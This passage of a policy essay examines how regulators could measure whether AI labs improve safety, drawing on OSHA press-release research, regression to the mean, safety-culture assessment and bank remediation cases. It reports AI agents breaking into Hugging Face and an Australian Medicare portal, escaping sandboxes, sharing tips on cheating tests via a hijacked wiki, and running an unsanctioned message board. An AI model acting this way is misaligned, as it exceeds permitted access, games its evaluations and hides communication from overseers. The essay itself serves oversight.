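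Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoffs to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson therefore compared what inspectors later found at other businesses near employers fined just above and just below a cutoff. His main sample has 9,761 inspections, made over the following three years, of businesses in the same sector as the fined site and within five kilometres of it.

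Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near sites fined just above the cutoff for a press release, compared with an average of about 2.3. But OSHA's offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), or 73%.

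The 73% figure is uncertain, because allowing for statistical error, the true fall could be anything from about a fifth to nearly all of the violations. The evidence that there was some effect is stronger, because the effect appears under several definitions of a neighbour. The effect weakens with distance, as one would expect if local news caused it, and at 50 kilometres the fall was 0.7 violations. Repeat or wilful violations fell too. Unlike the improvement in Chinese air, the effect showed no clear sign of fading over three years.

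Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In Johnson's 2017 draft the figure was at least 40, although the estimated fall in violations was the same. The conversion depends on assumptions, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

It is less clear that publicity improved compliance by the businesses OSHA named. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* reports that a press release improves compliance by the offending employer as well as its neighbours. Johnson found fewer violations at later inspections of sites fined above the cutoff, but when he excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the fall was less than half as large and could easily have been chance. That test included only 254 inspections, so it may have missed a real effect.

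The improvement among neighbours was large where unions were strong and absent where they were weak. Johnson attributes the safety improvements to employers' fear of how their staff will react to the news, for example by demanding higher pay or leaving.

This could apply to AI labs. Few of their researchers belong to a union, but they are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival. The publicity part of the mechanism is less promising, because OSHA was publicising violations that hardly anyone would otherwise have heard about. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, news outlets around the world reported it without a regulator's help. A press release might have more effect when the public doesn't know about a failure, such as a company ignoring its own rule on when to stop a training run.

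### Do inspections work without fines?

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on how governments enforce workplace safety. The team, led by Emile Tompa of Canada's Institute for Work & Health, searched 13 databases, found 11,947 records and kept 43 studies published between 1990 and June 2013.

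The review found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect, according to the Institute for Work & Health. The Safety Mag called the evidence on the second point "strong", but the institute's own description is safer to follow. These ratings describe how confident the reviewers were, not how many injuries a fine prevents.

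A study of American environmental inspections supports the same conclusion. According to Johnson's draft, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an inspection that led to a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while one without a fine had no detectable effect. They thought the fine worked by giving the regulator a reputation for being tough.

In another review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were much less sure. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines was uncertain. They rated the evidence as low or very low quality and called for randomised trials. The two reviews appeared within three years of each other, so new research probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. It may come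 from how strictly each team judged non-experimental studies.

Such studies deserve strict scrutiny because inspectors fine the sites where they find the most problems, and many of those sites would have improved anyway.

### How a useless meeting can seem to halve incidents

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 equally safe sites, and incidents happen independently at a steady average rate of 4 a year at each site. The yearly counts then follow a Poisson distribution. Some sites will have 1 incident this year and others 8, purely by luck.

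The regulator calls in the managers of every site with 7 or more. About 11% of sites reach that number, so it calls in about 111. We can work out their average number of incidents from the Poisson distribution:

4 × P(6 or more) ÷ P(7 or more) = 4 × 0.215 ÷ 0.111 ≈ 7.8

These sites were unusual only in their bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next year. They then average 4 incidents again, a fall of 48%, and about 89% of them drop below the threshold. The regulator could truthfully announce that incidents had almost halved at the sites it called in, even though the meetings had no effect.

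This is regression to the mean. A group chosen because of an extreme result will usually be closer to average the next time.

Real sites aren't equally safe, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. If half the sites average 3 incidents a year and the other half 5, the ones called in still go from about 8.0 incidents to 4.8, a fall of 41%, even if the summons changes nothing.

The regulator could test whether its meetings work by calling in only a randomly chosen half of the 111 sites. If the meetings have no effect, both halves would fall to an average of 4 incidents per site. If the meetings prevent a quarter of incidents, the half called in would fall to 3 instead. With about 55 sites in each half, the regulator would have a roughly 80% chance of detecting that difference.

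Some regulators will be unwilling to exempt half of the worst sites from meetings. They could instead compare sites that had 7 incidents, just enough to trigger a meeting, with sites that had 6, as Johnson did with fines just above and just below $40,000.

### Why AI labs are harder to study

There are only a handful of leading AI labs. If five labs each averaged 4 incidents a year, then in more than half of all years no lab would reach 7. When one did, the regulator couldn't divide a single lab into two groups to compare.

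Following one lab over time isn't much better. Suppose a hearing cuts a lab's average from 4 incidents a year to 2, and the lab has exactly 2 the next year. A lab that had changed nothing would still have 2 or fewer in about 24% of years. Incidents are also less independent than in the model, because one flaw can let many agents out in the same week, so the yearly count varies even more. Labs also run more agents each year, so the number of incidents could rise while the risk from each agent falls.

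Changes in disclosure could be an even bigger problem. According to California, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its known cases when the state sued. If a lab has 12 incidents one year and discloses 4, then has 8 the next year, after a hearing, and discloses them all, the public count doubles even though incidents fell by a third. OpenAI's promised review of old tests could also raise the count by finding cases that nobody had counted.

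Johnson faced a version of this problem, because OSHA learns about violations only at the sites it inspects. If publicity makes the most dangerous sites safer, they have fewer accidents and attract fewer inspections, which changes the mix of workplaces inspected. He therefore looked separately at inspections OSHA had planned in advance. Fines at neighbouring businesses fell by about as much as in the full sample, though the result was less certain.

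Comparing a summoned lab with another lab is also difficult, because the other lab may respond to the hearing too. In Johnson's study, neighbouring employers improved without being named, and AI labs watch each other more closely than most employers do. If a committee calls in OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tighten their sandboxes in response, comparing the two would make the hearing look ineffective.

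### Comparisons that could still help

A regulator could test whether summoning a lab's leaders works by comparing problems within the same lab. Suppose it calls them in over slow warnings to victims and doesn't mention weak sandboxes. If warnings get faster over the next six months and sandboxes don't improve, the meeting probably had an effect, because a general improvement at the lab should have helped both. If the meeting made the lab take all safety problems more seriously, this test would miss that effect. The regulator would also have to choose its measures before the meeting, so that nobody could pick the most flattering ones afterwards.

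It could also count blocked escape attempts. If a lab's monitoring stops agents from leaving their sandboxes about 400 times a month, that figure would normally vary by only about 20 through chance. A fall to 200 would be hard to attribute to chance, even if attempts cluster somewhat. The lab would have to use the same definition throughout and report the number of attempts per thousand hours of agent activity. It should also run some of the same tests on the same model before and after the meeting, because a new model may try to escape more or less often.

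Some measures could be tested in a proper experiment. VoxDev's *Air pollution in China* describes how researchers in China prompted some city governments to be more open about pollution and compared them with a control group. An AI regulator oversees too few labs to compare them this way, but a large lab has many training runs. Half of those runs could be randomly assigned to closer outside monitoring to see whether their staff respond faster to planted test alarms. This would show whether the monitoring works, but it couldn't measure the effect of summoning the chief executive, who is in charge of both halves.

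## Can a regulator observe and change safety culture?

Because there are only a few leading AI labs, a regulator may wait years before it can tell from incident counts whether a lab has become safer. Meanwhile, it could try to judge the lab's safety culture by finding out what staff do when safety conflicts with the company's other goals. Regulators of nuclear power, offshore oil and banking have tried this, and researchers disagree about whether they should have.

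### What assessors look for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Educational Resource* explains the traits that the NRC associates with a good safety culture. There are nine, which in plain terms are:

- leadership safety values and actions: leaders' decisions show that they care about safety
- problem identification and resolution: staff find problems early and fix them
- personal accountability: everyone takes responsibility for safety
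- work processes: people plan and control their work so that it stays safe
- continuous learning: staff look for safer ways of working and adopt them
- environment for raising concerns: people can speak up without fear of retaliation
- effective safety communication: what people tell each other keeps the focus on safety
- respectful work environment: people trust and respect one another
- questioning attitude: staff avoid complacency and look into anything that seems wrong

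An engineer at an AI lab would show a questioning attitude if she noticed that agents were overloading an internal service and, before repairing the service, asked what they were doing there.

Companies don't have to display these traits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) describes a positive safety culture as an "expectation", and a brochure from the agency (2011) adds that the traits "were not developed for inspection purposes". In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the agency for declaring good cultures "swell" without requiring anyone to have one.

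The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces part of what it recommends on safety culture. Its regulations forbid plants from punishing employees for raising safety concerns, so it can act against retaliation, though it can't fine a plant for low morale. According to the NRC, it held public workshops from December 2011, at the industry's request, to align its inspectors' terms with those that companies use to assess themselves. Shared terms make it easier for an inspector to compare a plant's account of its culture with what she finds there.

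### Surveys, interviews, meetings and records

A survey is the cheapest way to hear from everyone, and it lets a regulator compare results across teams and years. But managers can influence the results fairly easily, by running the survey just after a pay rise or hinting that a poor result will bring inspectors. Even if they don't, the overall result can mislead when the people closest to the danger are a small group. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 40 of whom test agents. If none of those 40 say they could stop unsafe work, but 85% of the other employees do, the lab's overall figure is still 83%.

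Stian Antonsen's *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009) compares a culture survey of the Snorre A platform, taken before Equinor lost control of a well there in 2004, with the investigations that followed the accident. The survey gave a favourable picture of the platform, but the investigators described something very different. Some of the gap may be hindsight, since people investigating a blowout look for bad habits. Even so, a regulator that relied on the survey would have had no reason to worry.

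Interviews can show why people answered as they did. An interviewer can ask an engineer to describe the last time she wanted to delay a test, whom she told and what happened next. It is much harder to answer such questions with a slogan. The company can still undermine the interviews by choosing the interviewees or sending a lawyer to sit in. Some people will also hold back without any pressure from management. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons why people keep quiet about safety, including rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. The regulator should therefore choose the interviewees itself and include junior staff. It should also be careful with quotations, because everyone in a team of six will recognise who complained.

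An assessor can also sit in on meetings. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, has done this since about 2011 with a team that includes organisational psychologists. The team attends board meetings at banks and insurers and watches who speaks, who challenges the chief executive and how the board responds to bad news. It also reads documents and interviews directors, so that its judgement of a board doesn't rest on a single meeting.

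People behave differently when someone is watching. Tara Behrend, an organisational psychologist who spoke at the same workshop, described surgical students who performed unnaturally because an AI training system was recording their mistakes. A board will probably behave better than usual when observed too, though it is difficult to stage a convincing argument when several people have to join in and none of them is used to disagreeing with the chair. The greater problem is that the real decisions may be made outside the meeting. If the head of research and the chief executive agreed on a launch date by text message the night before, the observer will see only a polite discussion of it.

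Records of staff concerns are probably the most useful evidence for a regulator. The regulator can trace a single warning to see who raised it, who read it, how long they took to reply, what they changed, and whether the person who raised it was still getting good assignments a year later. Tracing the warning about the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 would show how far that warning got.

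A regulator can learn much less from the total number of concerns. When Danish air traffic controllers began filing far more reports, nobody thought that flying in Denmark had become more dangerous. A lab with no reports could be very safe, or its staff could be too frightened to report anything. Incentives can make the numbers less reliable. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents may encourage them not to report any. Managers can also pad the records with trivial complaints that they close within a day. An inspector can partly get round this by asking for the ten concerns that took longest to resolve.

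None of these methods is reliable alone, but a company would find it hard to distort all four in the same direction. If 90% of staff say in a survey that they can raise concerns, but the records show that the last three people who did so left within months, the regulator knows to ask about those departures in interviews.

### Does a good culture mean fewer accidents?

Across many workplaces, staff who rate their company's attitude to safety highly tend to have fewer accidents, but it is harder to say which causes which. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) combined the results of earlier studies and found that past injuries predicted employees' ratings better than the ratings predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt will think less of their company's safety, so a survey may partly be measuring accidents that have already happened.

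Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) studied American nuclear plants, where the worst accidents are too rare to be used to compare plants' safety. They found that plants with better results on a staff survey of safety culture tended to do better on several other measures of performance, though the relationship varied by measure. Staff at well-run plants may simply be happier and so give better answers. The study supports using culture as one warning sign among several, but it can't show that improving a plant's survey score would make the plant safer.

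Most of the wider research concerns falls, cuts and other everyday injuries, which may have little to do with the risk of a disaster. The rate of personal injuries at BP's Texas City refinery had been dropping before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had taken the drop as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

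A culture assessment at the same refinery did detect the danger. Consultants had surveyed more than a thousand workers and interviewed over a hundred, many of whom said they feared being killed at work. Managers had the results about two months before the explosion. The method that failed at Snorre A gave a clear warning in Texas, perhaps because the consultants there also interviewed workers. But the assessment couldn't show which unit would explode or when, and it didn't lead managers to shut anything down in time.

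Even an accurate assessment will produce many false alarms if bad cultures are uncommon. If 10 of 100 sites have a dangerous culture, an assessment that catches 80% of the bad sites and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones will flag 8 bad sites and 9 good ones. Being flagged is a good reason for an inspector to visit a site, but it would be unfair to fine anyone based on it.

### Should regulators stick to rules?

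Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt argue against regulating safety culture in a 2013 book chapter, *Why Regulators Should Stay Away from Safety Culture and Stick to Rules Instead*. There is a good case for this view. A company can find out in advance whether it is breaking a rule, and a court can check, but a demand for the right values will mean different things to different inspectors, so the company can't know in advance whether it complies. If a regulator approves a company's culture and an accident follows, the company can say that the regulator shared its judgement. A company that knows inspectors are grading its attitudes may also put most of its effort into posters and speeches rather than safety.

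The main reply is that rules cover only the dangers people have foreseen. OpenAI's staff had no rule for dealing with a message board that the company's own agents had set up, but a curious employee with time to investigate might have dealt with it anyway. Companies can also satisfy rules on paper, as Equinor did at Mongstad, where Norwegian inspectors audited the maintenance system while the pipes rusted. Supporters of rules could answer that the inspectors should have looked at the pipes, which requires no theory of culture. They could add that a broad rule can cover surprises, for example by requiring a lab to stop a test until it can explain any unexpected communication between agents.

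Since 2002, Norway's offshore regulations have required companies to promote a sound culture for health, safety and the environment in every phase of their work. *Regulating the Intangible* (2017), a study of the results by Antonsen, Marie Nilsen and Petter Almklov, suggests that the requirement was more useful for getting companies to discuss culture than as a standard that inspectors could enforce.

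Equinor's record supports the same conclusion. The requirement was in force before all five incidents that Norway's Auditor General linked. The law's defenders can fairly say that nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without it, and that it gave inspectors a reason to raise management's behaviour with executives. When the Norwegian regulator got specific, in its 2020 order to Equinor, it asked whether employees had a proper say in safety, a question a company can answer with evidence.

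The Dutch approach relies less on law and more on observing people. Its supporters argue that several banks failed in 2008 because directors didn't challenge a dominant chief executive or a popular strategy. Such a bank may be beyond saving by the time it breaks a capital rule, but a psychologist observing board meetings might notice years earlier that nobody disagrees. Critics reply that a quiet meeting may mean the directors settled their differences beforehand, and that supervisors are not especially good at judging people. The central bank responds by using several kinds of evidence and discussing its findings with the board, which can dispute them. No published study appears to show whether the boards it observed later made better decisions than similar boards it didn't observe.

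A regulator can avoid much of this dispute by setting rules for the things that let people speak up and observing whether people actually do so. It could fine a lab that had no anonymous reporting channel or that sacked someone for using one. If interviews showed that staff thought the channel pointless, the regulator could inspect more often. It would then use its opinion of the culture to decide where to look, but would still need evidence of a broken rule before it punished anyone.

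### Changing what managers do

Some experimental evidence suggests that culture can change when managers behave differently. In a study published in 2002, the psychologist Dov Zohar had researchers regularly ask workers at a maintenance centre what their supervisors had recently talked to them about. The supervisors then received feedback on how often safety had come up. Compared with a control group, their teams had fewer minor injuries and wore ear protection more often, and workers' ratings of the safety climate improved.

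The supervisors learnt that someone was checking a particular habit and that their own bosses would see the results. They didn't need lectures about values. A regulator could ask a lab to do the same with the people who run its agent tests. But the experiment involved frontline supervisors and minor injuries, and a chief executive deciding whether to delay a flagship model is under very different pressures.

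The NRC tried to change a whole company's approach at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The company had put keeping the plant running ahead of finding the leak. The NRC kept the reactor shut until March 2004 and then required outsiders to assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years. These assessments made it harder for the company to improve just long enough to restart. As with Peach Bottom, though, we can't separate their effect from that of the two-year shutdown and the change of managers.

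### What AI labs have promised about culture

Regulators have published nothing similar about the inside of an AI lab, so outsiders have had to start with the companies' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which means their frameworks mention it barely or not at all.

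Nvidia scored highest, at 75%. It promised to make awareness of risk part of engineers' daily work, interview them about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 50% each for rather little. Anthropic had committed to regular information security training, and xAI had said it might survey employees about where AI was heading.

Stelling and colleagues gave companies a separate score for whether staff can speak up. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, got 90%. Both promised anonymous reporting, and Anthropic also promised to protect people who reported and not to use contracts to stop former employees from publicly criticising its safety. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but made no promise against retaliation. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework.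 They disclose this and published the reasons for every score so that others can check them.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which could be better or worse than what they do. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The researchers also did not try to judge whether a promised process would work, so a company gets credit for saying that it interviews engineers even if nobody acts on the answers. Companies also revise their frameworks. The researchers assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

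The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades labs on a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index, including their safety research and what they disclose about each model. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. That grade covers all of a lab's safety work, so it is a poor measure of culture alone. The July 2025 edition was more informative about culture. It found that OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press exposed restrictive terms in its exit agreements. OpenAI led its rivals on speaking up in this assessment despite doing badly in the other one, because the Institute looked for the policy itself, while the other team read only the framework.

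### What current and former employees say

On 13 October 2026, former employees of AI labs gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". According to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026), he said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

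The claim about blocked research is the most useful of these because an investigator could check it against the drafts and messages refusing publication that should exist. The other claims are mostly impressions, and they are becoming dated. Kokotajlo and Adler both left in 2024, well before the agents' break-ins, and Adler acknowledged that OpenAI's culture may have changed since. People who resign over safety and agree to testify are also likely to be among a company's harshest critics. Their evidence is still valuable, since they can say things that might get a current employee fired.

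The committee put this evidence to the companies the same afternoon. LBC reported that OpenAI's witness pointed to the scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that Anthropic's described his company's safety processes as "rigorous". Neither reply addresses whether staff can speak freely. The companies do not appear to have answered the claim about unpublished research.

People who left more recently make similar complaints. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In October he told New York City Council that AI companies have a start-up mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded to his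 resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's comments. Hubinger's support weakens Anthropic's claim to be acting responsibly, but it is quite good evidence that a senior employee there can disagree with the company in public.

In November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared their leaders would put profit before safety, and that some insiders wanted new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Axios drew on more than two dozen sources, which is too few to show how common these fears are at two companies with thousands of staff, but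 a regulator could find out through a confidential survey.

In the most serious allegation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, told the New York hearing that she wasn't involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was why they were fired. She added that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

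Both accounts could be true. Companies can reasonably dismiss someone for leaking security details to outsiders, and a policy against retaliation might not cover such leaks. The dismissals would look much worse if the researchers had first raised the problem internally and nobody had acted. A regulator could settle this by finding out whom they told, in what order, and what their managers did. Meanwhile, their former colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions, which affect whether the next person reports an escaped agent.

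British MPs can't easily find out about a lab's safety culture. When their committee asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic declined because the redacted parts were commercially sensitive. The committee's chair asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee has also opened a long-term inquiry that will include visits (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). A visit would let MPs meet people who run the tests, but the lab would probably choose which ones. An authority would need the company's consent or a legal power to survey the staff, pick its own interviewees or read the record of concerns,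 and a visiting committee has no such power over an office in San Francisco.

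## How can a regulator tell whether leaders keep their promises?

A regulator with access to a lab, whether by consent or by law, still has to decide what to check. Managers may sincerely promise changes after a failure and still not deliver them. For each promised change, the regulator needs to know whether staff made it, whether it still works months later, and whether it removed the cause of the failure.

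Suppose a lab promises an alarm that goes off whenever an agent under test reaches the internet. In March an inspector watches engineers set it off, which shows that the lab has installed it. She returns in September and finds that one team muted it in June because of false alarms. Even a working alarm may not fix the cause, since it only alerts people that an agent has got out, and someone still has to close the hole in the sandbox.

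### Four measures of follow-through

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | Actions the company reports as finished, as a share of all those it promised | Easy actions count as much as hard ones |
| Overdue actions | Unfinished actions past their original date, and how late each one is | Managers can keep moving the dates |
| Verified closure | Finished actions that an outsider checks and finds working, as a share of those checked | The company may steer the outsider to its best work |
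| Recurrence | Closed findings that inspectors come across again within a set period, such as a year | Inspectors who never go back will find nothing |

The closure rate shows only what the company believes or claims it has done. In Norway, companies reported fixes they hadn't made, so a regulator also needs to verify that closed actions were completed. Ideally it checks an action twice, when the company closes it and again about six months later.

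Regulators should tolerate some overdue actions, because an engineer who asks for another month to test an alarm properly may be taking the promise more seriously than one who finishes on time. If a regulator punishes every missed deadline, companies will meet their deadlines but do the work badly. Regulators should worry more when a company repeatedly extends the deadline for the same action.

Checking whether a problem recurs comes closest to showing whether a fix removed the cause but, as with repeat failures, the number of recurrences depends on how broadly the regulator describes the finding. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in tests. Fortune (2026) compared this to the message board that other agents set up on an OpenAI file-sharing service before the Hugging Face break-in. The two incidents count as a recurrence if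 the finding is about unauthorised messages between agents, but not if it is about a flaw in one website. The regulator should write down the description before the company starts the fix, so that nobody can narrow or widen it after the next incident.

### When 90% may mean 68%

Suppose a company reports that it has closed 36 of 40 promised actions, or 90%. An inspector picks 12 of the 36 at random, asks for proof, and finds that nine were carried out. In the other three cases, she finds a procedure that nobody follows, a training course that half the team missed, and a monitoring tool that staff have switched off.

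Nine out of 12 is 75%, so her best estimate is that 27 of the 36 actions work (36 × 0.75), or 68% of the original 40.

The sample is so small that the true figure could be quite different. The usual 95% confidence interval, adjusted for drawing from only 36 actions, is 18 to 33 working actions, or 45% to 83% of the 40. The inspector can be certain that fewer than 90% work, because three failures leave at most 33. But she can't tell whether the company has kept most of its promises or fewer than half of them.

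Checking more actions narrows the range considerably. If the regulator examined 24 and found 18 working, the range would be 23 to 30 working actions, or 58% to 75%.

The sample has to be random for this arithmetic to work. An inspector who picks the 12 actions that look most suspicious will probably find more failures, but she can't apply that rate to the rest. She should still check the most important actions, even if they aren't drawn, and report on them separately. She should also look at the four actions the company admits are unfinished, because a lab could close 36 actions on staff training and paperwork and leave open the one that would let a duty engineer stop a training run.

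### Promises that cost leaders something

A regulator can learn something about leaders' intentions from what they are willing to give up. Any chief executive can make promises, but one who intends to change nothing is less likely to give up money, staff or a product launch.

OpenAI's review of old tests costs about $15 million a month, based on the daily rate the company has given. The chips used for the review are perhaps a better sign that leaders are keeping their promises, since OpenAI could otherwise use them for research or customers. The company has also moved engineers to security work and shelved a model that failed its safety tests.

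Pay is missing from that list. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's board cancelled the 2017 short-term bonuses of its chief executive and other top executives after the country's financial crime agency sued the bank. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any comparable cut. A regulator could ask how much of each senior manager's bonus depends on safety, who decides whether they have earned it, and whether anyone lost pay over the events of July.

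Some expensive gestures have little to do with the original failure. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported that OpenAI offered Australia technical help and credits to strengthen its cyber defences. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reported that the credits come from a $1 billion fund. The credits may help the agencies that receive them, but they don't make OpenAI's agents easier to contain, and credits for a company's own services usually cost it less than their face value.

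Spending also measures effort, which can fade once the press loses interest. A regulator should ask for planned and actual figures every quarter, using the same definitions each time. Information Age reported that Kwon gave a "low double-digit" share of computing power for alignment, which is a rough starting point. If the share fell from 12% this winter to 6% next winter, a regulator could reasonably ask why.

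### Commonwealth Bank: capital released in two stages

Regulators in Australia and the United States have checked over several years whether bankers kept their promises, and in both countries they left a restriction in place while they checked.

The August 2017 lawsuit against the Commonwealth Bank accused it of failing to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, set up an inquiry. The inquiry reported in May 2018 that years of high profits had made the bank complacent about other risks, and it made 35 recommendations.

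The bank then gave APRA a legally enforceable undertaking to carry out a detailed plan. The consulting firm Promontory examined the bank's evidence and reported to APRA every three months. APRA also required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it was satisfied.

A bank that has to hold extra capital keeps the money, unlike a bank that is fined, but it must fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing. If the difference is six percentage points a year, the requirement cost the bank about A$60 million a year, less than 1% of its profit. The embarrassment may have mattered more to its managers, because the requirement showed publicly that the regulator still didn't trust the bank, and each Promontory report gave the press another chance to write about it.

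APRA halved the extra requirement in November 2020, about two and a half years after imposing it, because the bank had made good progress on the plan. It removed the other half in September 2022, nearly four and a half years after the start, when the bank had finished the plan and APRA was satisfied with the result.

Releasing the capital in stages let APRA reward progress without giving up all its leverage. But the bank paid Promontory to review it, which gave the firm some reason to be lenient. APRA reduced this risk by approving the appointment and doing its own supervision. The bank also published the reports.

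The bank has had compliance failures since. Australia's communications regulator penalised it A$3.55 million in 2023 for marketing emails that broke the spam law, and another A$7.5 million in 2024 for further breaches. Spam is very different from money laundering, so this doesn't show that the earlier fixes failed. But the inquiry had criticised the bank for dealing too slowly with known problems, and a second penalty for the same kind of breach looks like another example.

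### Wells Fargo: seven years under a cap

In February 2018 the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The Fed wanted the board to oversee managers properly and the bank to control its risks better.

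The bank had 60 days to submit its plans. After the Fed approved them and the bank carried them out, an outside firm would review the results. The order originally set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for this review, so the cap might have lasted only about a year. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

Wells Fargo's leaders had given unreliable accounts of the bank's progress. On 12 March 2019 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told a House committee that the bank had changed for the better. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of its regulators, said publicly that it was disappointed with the bank's performance under earlier orders. Sloan resigned about two weeks later. In 2021 the OCC fined the bank $250 million over its handling of struggling mortgage customers and its failure to comply with a 2018 order.

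When the Fed lifted the cap, it said the bank had met the conditions for removal, which covered the work on governance and risk, an outside review of that work, and the Fed's own assessment. The bank reportedly submitted the outside review in autumn 2024, so the Fed seems to have taken several months to consider it.

The order also required a second outside review after the Fed lifted the cap, to check whether the improvements worked and would last. The second review was sensible, but by then the Fed had given up its strongest means of pressure. APRA's approach was safer because it kept half of the extra capital requirement in place while it waited for the rest of the evidence.

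American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the seven years went into changing the bank and how much into convincing the Fed. But a regulator relying on Sloan's testimony would have lifted the cap much too early.

### A baseline from the Medicare breach

In its apology to Australia, OpenAI wrote that it was accountable for "following through on our promises". One of Kwon's promises in Sydney was to notify affected parties immediately. To judge whether warnings have become faster, a regulator needs to know how long they took before.

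Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November provide a baseline for how quickly OpenAI detects and reports a breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency.

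Kwon's promise addresses only the delay between noticing a break-in and warning people. A company that warns people within an hour of noticing a break-in, but takes two months to notice it, still leaves them exposed for two months. A regulator should measure the time taken to notice and the time taken to warn separately.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI shouldn't be blamed for the whole delay, but a phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have shortened it.

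The email was also more reassuring than OpenAI's later account. In September the company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. By the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Kwon is right that partial information is better than none, even though early notices often contain mistakes. But those mistakes make his promise of regular updates as important as his promise of speed, because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has no reason to change them.

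### A test for each promise

The table restates the promises Kwon and OpenAI made around the Sydney hearing as things an inspector could check. OpenAI does not appear to have given completion dates, so the dates here are proposals. The thresholds for failure are also proposals.

| Promise | Record to request | Test | Date | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected parties immediately | The times when staff detected each break-in, identified the victim and sent a warning | Measure every delay since 6 October, and ask victims to confirm the times | Monthly from January 2027 | A warning more than 48 hours after staff identify the victim |
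| Send regular updates | Every message to each victim | Compare the first notice with the final account | 30 days after each first notice | The victim learns of an important correction from someone else |
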